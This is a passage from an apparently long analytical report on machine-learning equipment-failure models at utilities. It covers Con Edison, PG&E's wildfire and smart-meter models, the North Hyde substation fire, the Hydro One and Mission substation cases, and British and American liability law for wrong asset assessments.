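Some early results were misleadingly good because Con Edison's databases mixed time zones and some dates recorded when a clerk entered an event, not when it happened. The consequences of a failure could therefore appear in the data before the failure itself, and the model "predicted" these failures perfectly. Rudin and colleagues also had to leave out data on neutral cables. Crews often added these cables after a serious event, so a high proportion of them was a sign that a manhole had already had a fire, but didn't help predict whether it would have another. A utility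 that tests a model on its own records is likely to have similar problems.

The models' effect on failures is less clear. In summer 2002, 908 of 4,590 network-days passed without a feeder failure. In summer 2009 the figure was 1,468, an improvement from about one day in five to one in three. The researchers show that this improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Con Edison was also replacing old cable during those years, and the version of the feeder model that ran every four hours had been in use only since July 2008, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes.

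The project's most convincing evidence about maintenance came from a comparison with a control group. Con Edison used to test feeders by applying a high direct voltage, which makes weak spots fail under controlled conditions. The researchers found that the tested feeders did no better than untested feeders that the company rated equally risky. Con Edison then added an alternating-current test, and as it refined this test, the tested feeders began to do better than the control group. A risk ranking alone would not have revealed the problem, because it identifies weak feeders but doesn't measure whether testing helps them.

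### PG&E's fire-risk rankings

PG&E supplies much of northern and central California, where failed equipment can start a wildfire. It ranks parts of its local network by multiplying the probability that equipment will start a fire by the damage a fire there would do. Separate models estimate how likely each type of equipment is to fail during the fire season, June to November. The transformer model, which mostly covers small units on poles, uses data such as age, manufacturer, peak load and temperature.

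Staff who will use a new version criticise it before PG&E approves it. Planners then combine the results with budgets, the availability of crews and legal commitments to decide what work to do. PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024) gives the results of tests on failures that the developers had kept out of the training data:

| Model | Failures in training data | Failures in test data | Score (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) |
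|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers: leaks | 326 | 125 | 0.78 |
| Transformers: other equipment failures | 5,895 | 1,945 | 0.77 |
| Switches | 189 | 92 | 0.67 |
| Voltage regulators | 154 | 60 | 0.62 |

The score is the chance that the model ranks a piece of equipment that failed as riskier than one that didn't. For voltage regulators, the model gets this order wrong almost four times in ten. The test failures come from the same years as the training failures, so the scores may overstate how well the models predict failures in a future season. PG&E deserves credit for publishing its weak results along with its strong ones, which few utilities or suppliers do.

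In the switch model, remotely controlled switches are also more likely to fail. Nobody has fully explained this pattern, and PG&E lists it as a question for research. Frequent use might wear these switches out, or the company might record their failures more reliably. Until the cause is known, it would be risky to replace switches because of this pattern.

Outside reviewers have examined several versions of PG&E's models. In 2021 the company hired the consultancy E3 to review the version it was then using. The *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the model predicted the location of fires better than its predecessor but added little to what PG&E's experts already knew. When E3 asked which decisions the new model had changed, PG&E could not provide a list because it kept no formal record of plans before and after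 experts saw the results.

PG&E gave examples in which the model's assessments matched those of its experts. This is some evidence that the model is sound, but a model that always matched the experts would never improve a decision. The equipment models have changed a great deal since 2021, so the current ones may improve decisions more, but it is hard to tell without a record of what experts would have done if they had not had the model.

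*Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a staff draft from the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, examines how three California utilities, including PG&E, model the damage a fire would do. It does not assess their estimates of equipment failure. The usual equations for how fire spreads come from laboratory experiments with winds below 12 miles per hour, equivalent to about 30 in the field. Gusts in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 reached about 100 miles per hour. The draft therefore advises California's safety regulator to be cautious about decisions that depend on the absolute size of a modelled risk. An error that affects all circuits similarly may not change their ranking, but it will distort any comparison between the risk and the cost of reducing it.

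A model also can't help with equipment it leaves out. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), part of the monitoring that California's utilities commission requires, describes an internal PG&E review of substations. It found that the company's risk models did not adequately account for protective relays (the devices that detect a fault and signal a breaker to open) or batteries. PG&E also had no single register of its equipment.

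PG&E ran "minor" substation equipment, such as batteries, until it failed. It spent about $43,000 of the roughly $6.9 million approved for planned battery replacements, explaining that other substation work had a higher priority. The report contains no evidence that the models caused this decision. But planners can easily put a transformer with a high risk score ahead of a battery with no score, even though a breaker may fail to open without a working battery.

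### Warnings from smart meters

PG&E also uses machine learning to find individual transformers that may be about to fail. In 2021 it announced a program to predict failures within 30 days among about 900,000 local transformers that have no backup supply. Engineers reviewed each prediction, and crews then visited the site. Vanrenen reports in *Like a 'Car Check-Engine Light'*, an article on PG&E's own news site, that engineers had completed more than 200 reviews by October 2021 and confirmed an anomaly in nearly 70% of them.

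Utilities rarely publish such a figure. A rate of 70% would be very high if it counted only transformers that were about to fail, but it may include loose connections on transformers that would have run for years. An engineer's confirmation may also add little evidence if it relied on the same meter data. The article does not report how many transformers failed without a warning.

Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) describes how PG&E has developed its current model, IONA, which uses voltage and load readings from customers' smart meters, along with weather and past failures. A second program now sorts IONA's findings into common types, such as a failing winding or a loose neutral connection. The engineers who review each case see graphs that compare the load with the transformer's rating and mark periods of high wind or heat. PG&E also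 runs a physics-based model that calculates voltage drops across each transformer, because the two models sometimes find different problems. A department of about twenty people handles the warnings and sends out crews.

PG&E recently retrained IONA on its own successful interventions from 2023 and 2024, as well as on transformers whose failure had required emergency repairs. IONA can therefore also learn from transformers that engineers replaced in time. But if PG&E counts an intervention as a success whenever an engineer agreed with the warning, IONA will learn to produce warnings that engineers accept, whether or not the transformers would have failed. Opening the transformers that crews remove would help PG&E judge which warnings were correct.

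PG&E credited its monitoring devices and software with preventing nine potential fires in 2025, as of 10 October. It credited smart-meter data and the system that includes IONA with preventing six of them. PG&E's count includes causes such as trees touching live lines and unauthorised wiring, so some of the nine may not have involved equipment failures. The company also estimated that useful warnings from all its monitoring had saved about $4 million in repair work.

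PG&E does not claim to have proved that the new monitoring reduces fires. It told Filsinger Energy Partners that it had installed the monitoring on less than 1,000 miles of line and would need several fire seasons to get a statistically meaningful result.

### What holds utilities back

The British government has asked Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy, to review the use of AI in electricity networks. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) draws on over 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews. Respondents reported maintenance as one of the main uses, but many promising projects are still trials. Yu's final review is covered later, with the government proposals.

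Yu groups the obstacles under four headings. Data often exist but are scattered, inconsistent or too slow to reach the people who need them. A company that adopts AI bears the costs and risks, while many of the benefits go to the electricity system as a whole. Companies are unsure how to test and monitor AI and who is accountable for it, so they may avoid even mature technology. Many also lack the skills and leadership to fit AI into their existing work.

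The first obstacle matches what Duke and Con Edison found when they tried to use their own records. Pooling data may at least help with the shortage of failures. EPRI's *P34.002* describes plans for 2026 to add more records to a circuit-breaker database shared by many utilities and to compare each utility's results with the others' anonymised results.

Yu's interim findings do not show which obstacle matters most, because they do not include the number of people who named each one. One of the two surveys went only to technology suppliers and research organisations, and suppliers have a reason to blame slow adoption on their customers' data or caution. Some trials may have ended because the model wasn't good enough, as Duke's early attempts did, and a supplier could describe that as a lack of trust.

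DNV's *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust* lists a lack of confidence in data quality, model behaviour and governance among the main reasons that projects stall after a trial, citing evidence from network innovation projects. DNV has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells assurance, which is testing and review that gives others evidence that a system works as claimed. Yu reached a similar diagnosis without that interest.

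Energy Systems Catapult's *AI risks for energy networks*, from a British innovation centre, draws on interviews and existing research. The main risk it describes is in automatic control, where programs with conflicting aims might make the network unstable, or an error in one program might set off a chain of errors in others. This risk is lower for a condition assessment that an engineer reads before acting. The report also recommends that companies tell each other about their near misses with AI, which applies just as well to condition assessment.

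Even good data and an accurate model may not lead to a decision. In *Digitalisation*, Banovic (2026) argues that many organisations monitor equipment continuously but have not defined who must respond to an alarm or when to involve someone senior, so people put the decision off. Banovic edits Transformer Magazine, and his column draws on experience rather than figures. He also predicts that AI will increase the need for experts because it will find faults earlier, when they are harder to interpret. Duke's faster reviews suggest that AI can also save experts a lot of time on routine cases.

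### Good catches and missed failures

A "good catch" is a fault that a utility finds and fixes before the equipment fails. PG&E circulates examples inside the company every week, and Duke listed avoided costs from good catches among the benefits it wanted from its program. These examples help engineers see what a model can do, but they are poor evidence of how much it is worth, because the company has to assume that the equipment would have failed without the repair.

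Suppose inspectors at the invented company find something to repair in 20 of the 54 transformers its model flagged, including the 4 that were going to fail. The company could report 20 good catches and, at £10 million per failure, claim to have avoided £200 million of losses. The true figure is £40 million, because only 4 of the 20 would have failed. To estimate it, the company would multiply the cost of a failure by each repaired transformer's chance of failing without the repair, which averaged 20%, and add up the results.

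The company's list of good catches would also leave out the fifth failing transformer, which the model missed. Misses may appear in its outage records, but someone has to check what the model had predicted for each failure. Con Edison and Columbia did this routinely with feeders, so their results are more informative than a list of successes.

A company can look for misses before equipment fails by inspecting some of the equipment that its assessments rated as low priority. Filsinger Energy Partners, PG&E's monitor, did this with 400 structures, mostly poles, for which PG&E had scheduled low-priority repairs. After the monitor questioned 19 of them, PG&E moved 5 to a more urgent category. The monitor deliberately chose many older cases, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole network. Machine learning was not involved, but a utility could use the same method to check a random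 sample of the transformers that its model rates as healthy.

PG&E plans a larger test of this kind, in which it will inspect the same 20,000 poles from the ground and from the air. Neither group of inspectors will know what the other found, and a third party will compare the results. The test evaluates inspection methods, not a failure model, but it will show what each method misses as well as what it finds.

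Overrides are even harder to study from outside, because none of the three utilities appears to have published how often its engineers reject a model's recommendation or how often those rejections turn out to be right. Duke's experts already record comments when they mark a transformer as stable or ready for replacement. Duke could compare those comments with later failures and with what engineers find inside the transformers they remove, to learn which reasons for disagreeing with the software deserve the most weight.

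## Investigations of equipment failures

Utilities seldom publish the failures that their assessments missed, but a large blackout usually brings in outside investigators who can read the maintenance records. On 20 March 2025 a transformer fire at the North Hyde substation in west London cut off 71,655 customers and led Heathrow Airport to close. NESO investigated the fire and did not report machine learning as a cause, but the case is still relevant because somebody has to record a model's warning, compare it with other risks and act on it, just as they would with a laboratory result.

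### The fire at North Hyde

National Grid Electricity Transmission owned the substation's three large transformers. SGT1 and SGT3 dated from 1968, stood side by side and carried the load. SGT2, built in 2010, was on standby about 30 metres away.

At 23:21 one of SGT3's bushings failed and the transformer caught fire. Protective equipment disconnected it in about a tenth of a second and SGT2 switched in automatically, so at first nobody lost power. But the fire damaged SGT1's control wiring, and fragments of the burst bushing probably hit one of SGT1's bushings. After 28 minutes SGT1 disconnected too. SGT2 was undamaged, but it shared a circuit with SGT1, so the substation lost its whole supply.

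Heathrow had two other supply points but could not switch its internal network to them quickly, and its plans allowed 10 to 12 hours for the change. The airport had thought it unlikely that it would lose a supply point, and National Grid told NESO that it had not known how such a loss would affect the airport.

National Grid hired Doble to examine the wreckage. Doble found signs of moisture and arcing in the failed bushing, no arcing in the other two high-voltage bushings, and no sign of a fault in the main tank. The most likely explanation is that water got into the bushing and caused a short circuit. London Fire Brigade also investigated and reached the same conclusion, though the fire destroyed too much evidence for anyone to be certain.

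### A warning that nobody followed up

In July 2018, during basic maintenance, National Grid took oil samples from SGT3's bushings. The sample from the bushing that later failed had a category 1 moisture level, the worst in the company's guidance. According to the guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". The transformer should have stayed switched off until the company had replaced the bushing or taken other steps to control the risk. National Grid recorded the reading in its online system but returned SGT3 to service without doing either.

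NESO blames ineffective controls and does not name a person who should have ordered the replacement. In December 2020 the company issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling, including who was responsible for each task. The procedure did not require anyone to check old results, so nobody reviewed the 2018 reading. When Ofgem (2025) opened an enforcement investigation, it described the cause of the fire as a preventable technical fault.

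National Grid then tried several times to schedule SGT3's next basic maintenance:

| Planned date | Why the work did not happen |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to other work that it considered higher risk |
| 10 October 2022 | A problem arose on SGT1 shortly beforehand, and the company could not fit the work into the next planning year, which ended in March 2024 |
| 2 September 2024 | A defect at a nearby substation meant that the network needed North Hyde |
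| 19 May 2025 | National Grid moved the work to 17 November 2025 because of the availability of its resources; the fire came before either date |

Each postponement looks reasonable by itself, but the decision in 2021 depended on a comparison of risks, and SGT3 would probably have ranked much higher if the planners had known about the moisture. Under the old policy, the maintenance was due by March 2023. A new policy that year extended the interval between rounds from four years to five, which moved the due date to March 2024 without any change in the transformer.

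The maintenance might not have caught the problem anyway, because National Grid plans bushing sampling separately. But NESO argues that the company could have used the outage to take new samples, which might have drawn attention to the old result.

From December 2022, National Grid surveyed SGT3 every three months with infrared cameras and radio-frequency equipment because its maintenance was going to be late. These surveys could not detect the moisture itself, and the last one, in December 2024, raised no concerns. The next was due three days after the fire. National Grid had followed its policy for late maintenance, which was mainly meant to keep people on site safe, but nobody had chosen the surveys to check for a wet bushing.

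### A score of 12.7 out of 100

Before the fire, SGT3's end-of-life score was 12.7, on a scale from 0 for a new transformer to nearly 100 for a worn-out one. National Grid saw no reason in this score to replace the transformer or take it out of service. The score did not cover the bushings. It may well have been accurate for the parts it did cover, since oil samples from the main tank had raised no concerns and Doble found no fault there.

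The consequences of a failure were also worse than anyone had worked out. SGT1 and SGT3 stood too close together for a fire barrier, so the site relied on a water-spray system to suppress oil fires. A 2022 review found that the system did not work. In July 2024 a contractor warned that a fire on any of the three transformers "would not be suitably suppressed", and eight months later the system had still not been repaired. National Grid thinks even a working system would probably have failed against an explosion like this one. NESO could not establish what difference a working system would have made.

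National Grid had no risk assessment for the site as a whole, and no rule required one. When it postponed SGT3's maintenance, its process did not account for the broken fire system. In terms of the cost-ratio rule, the company underestimated both the probability of a failure and the loss it would cause.

### DNV's audit of 20 substations

Ofgem wanted to know whether North Hyde was a one-off, so it had National Grid commission an audit from the consultancy DNV. In *DNV Independent Asset Audit*, Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues (2025) compared National Grid's policies with international guidelines, checked its records and inspected equipment at 20 substations. They concluded that the company "adheres to good asset-condition, health-data management and general asset management practices".

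Their figures for work completed on time are more mixed:

| Work | Completed on time | Number late |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, intermediate and major maintenance | 99.8% | 1 |
| Oil samples from main tanks | 93.8% | 192 |
| All routine maintenance and inspection | 77.4% | 466 |
| Oil samples from bushings | 72.8% | 25 |

National Grid is therefore most often late with the test that found SGT3's fault. Cliteur and colleagues expected a lower figure for bushings because sampling them requires an outage, which explains the delays but doesn't reduce their risk.

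The 99.8% is based on when staff closed each work order, and the audit counts postponed work separately, so the maintenance that SGT3 never received might not have lowered the figure. NESO reported a different measure for May 2025, when 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers (13%) were outside their normal maintenance cycle. The company's target allows up to 15%, so it was meeting its policy.

When a bad result led to a work order, National Grid's asset engineers gave the order a priority but no deadline, so the auditors could not calculate how much of this work was late. They noted that other companies also lack such deadlines, and recommended adding them. A deadline would have helped in SGT3's case only if somebody had first raised a work order for the bushing.

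The audit also checked end-of-life scores. A spreadsheet calculates the scores for circuit breakers, but engineers assign the two main components of a transformer's score, which describe the insulation and the effects of heat, using written guidance that Ofgem has approved. Cliteur and colleagues called this approach more subjective, yet their own transformer scores agreed with National Grid's. This agreement is good evidence that engineers apply the method consistently, but it can't show that the method predicts failures, because the auditors used the same method, which would have left out SGT3's bushing no matter who did the scoring.

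Engineers had raised one circuit breaker's score above the limit in National Grid's policy because of a known problem with that family of breakers, and an internal review had approved the change. The company therefore already had a way to override a score when an engineer knew something the formula left out, but nobody appears to have used it for SGT3.

### Why the audit and the fire are compatible

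A company can manage most of its equipment well and still lose track of a serious warning. If it follows up 99% of 1,000 such warnings, 10 remain open, and an audit of a sample of its work will mostly find good practice.

The audit was also poorly suited to finding another case like SGT3. Cliteur and colleagues found no case in which human error in a manual process had led National Grid to miss necessary work, but they based this on the equipment with the worst health indicators, which might not have included a transformer with a score of 12.7. Visual inspections would not have helped either, because the moisture in SGT3's bushing was invisible from outside. By the time of the audit, National Grid had also begun checking all its recorded oil samples for missing follow-up, so it may already have found the worst cases.

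National Grid was DNV's customer, and DNV wrote the report as an adviser, a role it keeps separate from its formal assurance work. The report's criticisms suggest that this relationship did not make DNV uncritical. Still, the favourable verdict is best read as a judgement of National Grid's general practice, and is much weaker evidence that no other warning has gone unanswered.

### The action plan

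In March 2026 Ofgem's *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026) welcomed the verdict but asked for improvements in five areas. National Grid (2026) replied two days later with an outline plan:

| Area | What National Grid promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | Justify or change maintenance requirements that differ from them | 30 April 2026 |
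| Performance targets | Compare its targets with the industry's, including those for defects and bushing samples | 31 December 2026 |
| Late maintenance | Alert senior staff more reliably and track completion | 30 April 2026 |
| Bushings | Find out why samples are late and update the procedure | 30 April 2026 |
| New asset management software | Report on progress, including target dates for work that follows a bad result | Every quarter, with the first full update in June 2026 |

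Ofgem had also asked National Grid to remove any ambiguity from its bushing guidance about what staff should do, and the company reported that change as complete. Clearer wording should help, but the promise to track late work is probably more important, because the 2018 guidance was already fairly clear that the bushing needed replacing.

Public evidence of progress since March mostly concerns the software, Maximo. National Grid's *Digitalisation Strategy* (2026), published in May, reports that the company had completed the initial installation of the work management module and had started on one for equipment health. It puts progress on asset management software at 0% of what the company plans by 2031. National Grid also plans to use more AI while keeping people accountable for decisions. One aim is for control systems to reduce the load on equipment automatically when sensors show signs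 of failure.

Other companies may have similar gaps. An industry group's review of how companies manage the highest-voltage substations was due to finish in autumn 2026, according to the British energy department's response to the investigation, *NESO's North Hyde report* (DESNZ, 2025).

### Hydro One's wrong and ignored scores

Hydro One, which owns nearly all of Ontario's transmission network, gave two of its transformers the worst possible rating but left them in service, and both failed. The outages lasted 200 minutes in 2013 and 220 minutes in 2015.

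The Auditor General of Ontario's *Hydro One* (2015) compared the condition ratings Hydro One gave its regulator with the transformers it then replaced. The company had rated 18 transformers as very poor when it applied for higher charges for 2013 and 2014. It replaced only 4 of them, along with 37 others it had rated in better condition. Two of the 14 it left in place failed.

Of the 41 transformers that Hydro One replaced, the application had also wrongly listed 27 as good or very good. The auditor blamed unreliable internal systems for reporting the condition of equipment, and machine learning is not reported as a cause. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's 2017 follow-up, the company did use planning software called Asset Analytics, and most of the auditor's recommendations concerned improving that software and the company's data quality.

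The 14 transformers rated "very poor" had two failures in three years. At the rate in CIGRE's newer survey, 14 transformers would be expected to have about 0.1 major failures in that time. The auditor may have counted less serious failures than CIGRE does, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the rating did identify transformers at higher risk.

Hydro One refused to reconsider its practice of replacing equipment in good condition before equipment in very poor condition. The practice can be reasonable. Replacing a worn transformer whose customers have a second supply may be less urgent than replacing a sounder one whose customers have none, and engineers may know that a rating is wrong. But Hydro One had used the very poor ratings to justify higher charges. If it thought the ratings were a bad guide to what needed replacing, it should have told the regulator.

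In routine work, too, the main bottleneck was completing maintenance rather than detecting problems. Hydro One's backlog of preventive maintenance orders for its transmission stations grew from 3,211 in 2012 to 4,730 in 2014, and the auditor concluded that the lack of maintenance had led to failures. A model that produced more warnings would have added to this backlog. Clearing it would have cost $8.3 million, compared with $148 million for replacing 26 transformers in very poor condition.

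### Photographs of damage in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire that began in a circuit breaker cubicle at PG&E's Mission substation cut off power to more than 120,000 customers in San Francisco. PG&E hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause, and Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) does not report machine learning as a factor.

The most likely cause was an insulating board that the breaker's metal arms passed through. The arms probably touched the edges of the holes, and the board's surface broke down, with moisture and dirt contributing. The heater meant to keep the cubicle dry was wired to run only when both breakers in that part of the equipment were open. One was closed, so the heater was probably off.

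In early November, PG&E removed the previous breaker and photographed worn metal on its arms and matching marks on the board. On 16 November it installed another breaker in the same cubicle, and the fire started 34 days later. Exponent found similar damage on boards from other cubicles. It has left the underlying management causes to a separate report, so it is too early to say whether anyone recognised the damage in the photographs as dangerous.

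California's utilities commission found that PG&E had not carried out its own recommendations after a 1996 fire at the substation, according to Local News Matters.

### What a better model would have changed

Most of the transformer models that utilities use would not have predicted the North Hyde fire. Gas levels in SGT3's main tank were unremarkable, so an accurate gas model would have classified the transformer as healthy. A model trained to reproduce the end-of-life score would have done the same.

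Such a model could have made things worse. The truck technicians Harris and Yellen studied saved money by skipping repairs when their software gave no alert. A National Grid planner who saw a good score from a well-tested program would have had one more reason to postpone SGT3's maintenance.

The quarterly surveys could have misled a model in a similar way. Suppose engineers put the chance that a bushing will fail at 20%, and that a failing bushing passes a survey 90% as often as a sound one. One clean survey lowers the chance to 18%. A model that treated nine clean surveys as independent evidence would lower it to 9%. But if the bushing passes every time because the surveys can't detect moisture, the later surveys add almost no evidence and the chance is still about 18%.

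A model that used the moisture reading would have ranked SGT3 near the top. A simple threshold in the company's guidance had already done that in 2018, but the model would have included the reading every time it updated the ranking, so planners would have seen it when they compared jobs in 2021. Suppose they had one outage to allocate, and the competing transformer had a 3% chance of failing. They would have given the outage to that transformer if they put SGT3's chance of failing at 0.3%, as its score might have suggested, but to SGT3 if they put it at 20%.

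But a database search for category 1 readings without a completed replacement would have found SGT3 with almost no effort, so National Grid did not need machine learning for this. A language model might be useful at companies that keep such results in free text, provided someone checks what it finds.

A permanent monitor on the bushing is the new technology with the strongest case at North Hyde. NESO thinks continuous monitoring might have detected partial discharge or arcing before the fire. Software could have checked the signal for changes. Ofgem had allowed National Grid £18.65 million for such equipment. The company chose sites using factors such as the age and past performance of their equipment, and North Hyde did not qualify. A model trained on the same factors might well have excluded the site too.

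A better model with better data might have corrected Hydro One's 27 wrong ratings, but it would not have prevented the two failures, because the company had already given those transformers its worst rating and left them in service.

The San Francisco fire is a more promising case for machine learning. Image recognition software could in principle have flagged the marks on the insulating board in photographs that PG&E took more than a month before the fire. But the software would have needed examples of similar damage to learn from, and these may not have existed before investigators opened the other cubicles. If engineers had already seen the damage and judged it acceptable, a flag would also have had to change their minds.

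These cases can't show how often machine learning would help. Investigators work backwards from a failure, so they tend to find warnings that someone ignored but rarely learn how many similar warnings were not followed by a failure. SGT3's "imminent" fault took six years and eight months to cause a fire, and an engineer who had seen several such bushings survive might reasonably have begun to doubt the guidance. If only SGT3's bushing failed among those with category 1 readings at National Grid over that period, the failure rate was about 3% a year if there were 5 such bushings and about 0.3% if there were 50. A statistical model could use records of these bushings to estimate which wet ones are most urgent, and National Grid's review of its past oil samples should provide the initial data.

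## Who answers in law when an assessment is wrong

When a transformer fails, the regulator may penalise the utility, injured people may sue it, and the utility may try to recover its losses from a supplier. Each case has a different legal test. Almost all the law comes from failures in which machine learning had no known part, including those at Harker, North Hyde and Smokehouse Creek.

### A British utility's duties

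Section 9(2) of the Electricity Act 1989 requires a transmission licensee to develop and maintain an efficient, co-ordinated and economical network. Condition B7 of its licence requires it to have the resources to run its business properly and meet its other obligations. Neither rule prescribes a method of assessing equipment, and Ofgem (2025) leaves asset management to licensees.

A licensee that relies on a model has the same duties as one that relies on engineers. According to Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), using AI neither excuses a breach of a licence condition nor makes it less serious. A company can't outsource its accountability to a supplier. Ofgem can impose a penalty of up to 10% of turnover.

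Evidence about the model could still help the company. Not every equipment failure is a breach, so Ofgem first has to decide whether the company maintained its network properly. Records showing that the company tested the model, knew its error rate and inspected equipment the model couldn't assess would be relevant. Ofgem may also consider whether the company followed recognised standards. The company's case is much weaker if it relies on the software's healthy rating and nobody had checked whether such ratings were reliable.

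Safety law is stricter in one respect. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer prosecuted for breaking this duty must prove it could not reasonably have done more. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), courts have expected employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the expected harm, and the whole £10 million loss were harm to people, the invented company's cost-ratio threshold for an inspection would fall from 0.5% to about 0.17%. The law sets no fixed multiple, so a company has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

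### Funding tied to asset risk

British network companies also answer to Ofgem for how much risk their spending removes. The Network Asset Risk Metric measures each asset's risk in pounds, as its probability of failure multiplied by the cost of the consequences. Ofgem funds a company to reduce the total risk across its assets by an agreed amount over several years, through replacement and refurbishment. If the company achieves a smaller reduction without a good reason, Ofgem can take back money and add a penalty.

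A health score therefore affects a company's income. The common method that British distribution companies use converts a health score H into a yearly probability of failure:

P = K × [1 + CH + (CH)²/2 + (CH)³/6].

K is a constant for each type of asset, C is 1.087, and the method treats any score below 4 as 4. Compared with a score of 4, a score of 8 gives a probability about 5.5 times as high, and a score of 10 about 10 times as high.

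Suppose a transformer's failure would cost £10 million, and a score of 4 gives it a 0.3% chance of failing in a year. That puts its risk at £30,000 a year. If a model wrongly scores it 8, the risk appears to be about £165,000. If the company then replaced this sound transformer, it would appear to remove far more risk than it actually did. A company could benefit from such errors without intending to, so Ofgem has a reason to check scores even when nothing has failed. Ontario's regulator had a similar problem with the ratings behind Hydro One's higher charges.

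The metric is a poor test of whether a company handled one transformer properly. It adds up risk across thousands of assets, so a company could meet its target while ignoring an urgent warning about one of them.

### Harker and North Hyde

The Harker case shows how Ofgem enforces the general duties. National Grid Electricity Transmission let concrete foundations and supports at its Harker substation in Cumbria deteriorate until steel reinforcement was exposed in places. It also planned the repairs badly and bought too few spare parts, which contributed to a halt in upgrades it had to finish before connecting a customer. The failures ran from November 2016 to November 2021, according to Ofgem (2026).

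In Ofgem's *Decision of the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority to close its investigation* (2026), the company acknowledges that it should have had a more formal and thorough system for inspecting the structures at issue, assessing their risk and repairing them. It agreed to pay £20 million. The case did not concern electrical equipment, and the decision doesn't mention a blackout. A company can therefore pay heavily for poor inspection and planning before any equipment fails.

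Ofgem closed the case by "Alternative Action", accepting the payment and the admissions instead of imposing a formal penalty. The money goes to a redress scheme for energy projects run by charities and community organisations, so it does not directly compensate the generators whose connections the company delayed. Redress may differ little from a penalty for the company that pays it. Britain's top court has ruled that £28 million of redress from ScottishPower was similar to a penalty and that the company could not deduct it from its taxable profits, according to Law360's *ScottishPower's £28M Redress Payments Are Not Deductible*.

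The North Hyde investigation concerns the same two duties. According to Ofgem's *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations*, the question is whether breaches relating to the condition of the substation's assets led to the loss of supply. Opening the case did not imply a finding against the company, and the case was still open on 13 May 2026, when the directors signed National Grid's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*.

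The directors do not expect the outcome to have a material effect on the group's finances, but the group is so large that even a serious breach might not have one. The group's auditor set the threshold for a material error in the accounts at £180 million, nine times the Harker payment. Ofgem took four years over the Harker case, so a decision on North Hyde may not come soon.

Ofgem accepted that National Grid calculates its end-of-life scores accurately according to the agreed methods. But those scores did not cover the bushing where the fire began, so the favourable audit of the company's substations doesn't settle the case.

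### Compensation after a blackout

A penalty doesn't compensate the people who lost money. The Electricity Act lets someone sue a company for breaking an Ofgem order, but it gives no general right to sue for breaching a licence condition. Most claimants without a contract would have to prove negligence by showing that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

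English courts usually refuse compensation for purely financial loss. In the leading case, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor negligently cut the power cable to a factory that melted metal. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal ruined in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it. It refused £1,767 for the profit on four more melts that the factory couldn't carry out while the power was off.

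This rule would be a serious obstacle to claims by businesses affected by North Hyde. Airlines put the cost of Heathrow's closure at £80 million to £100 million, and the airport was considering legal action in July 2025, according to Electrical Review's *Heathrow mulls legal action against National Grid for fire shutdown* (2025). Much of the cost of cancelled flights is probably the kind of loss for which the court refused damages in *Spartan Steel*. A contract could give a customer better rights, but electricity connection contracts commonly limit liability too.

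The utility may therefore pay far less than a failure costs everyone else. If its asset managers count only the company's own losses in L, they will set too high a threshold for acting from the public's point of view. Ofgem's penalties and the risk metric, which includes the consequences for customers, partly correct this.

### Negligence in the United States

American negligence law has a version of the cost-ratio rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if

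B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss. Rearranged, this is p > C/L. American courts don't always apply the formula literally, and juries often decide what was reasonable without it, but it gives the company's lawyers and its asset managers a common way to discuss a decision.

The probability should be the one a careful company would have estimated beforehand. After a fire, the claimant's lawyer can show the jury an alarm the company didn't act on. The company can reply that 50 of its 54 alarms that year were false. That explains why it didn't replace the transformer, but not why nobody did a much cheaper inspection.

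A company might also be negligent for not using a model. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had received weather forecasts by radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A claimant could make the same argument about machine learning once there is good evidence that it prevents failures. There is little such evidence at present, so the argument would be easier to make about a company that failed to run a cheap database search for dangerous readings that nobody had followed up.

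Many American utilities have regulator-approved tariffs that limit their liability for blackouts unless they were grossly negligent. After New York's 1977 blackout, a jury found Con Edison grossly negligent, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). Four years later, in *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, the same court rejected a claim against Con Edison by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs during the blackout. His landlord had the contract for electricity in that part of the building, and the court wanted to keep the utility's liability within manageable limits.

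California law is much stricter about fires. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility can be liable for property damage if its equipment was a substantial cause of the fire, even if it was not negligent. An excellent model and thorough records would not protect the utility from those claims, although the records could affect whether customers or shareholders ultimately pay.

### The prudence test

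American regulators decide who pays by asking whether the utility acted prudently. A decision is prudent if a reasonable, competent person would have made it with the information and tools available at the time. The outcome doesn't count, so a decision can be prudent even if the transformer fails the next day. If the regulator finds the decision imprudent, it bars the utility from recovering the cost through customers' bills, and shareholders pay.

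In 2017 California's utilities commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million in costs from three wildfires that its equipment had started in 2007. The commission found that the company had not managed its equipment reasonably before the fires. The case did not involve machine learning. A 2019 state law made this test easier for utilities to pass in wildfire cases: the commission now presumes that a utility with a valid safety certificate acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt.

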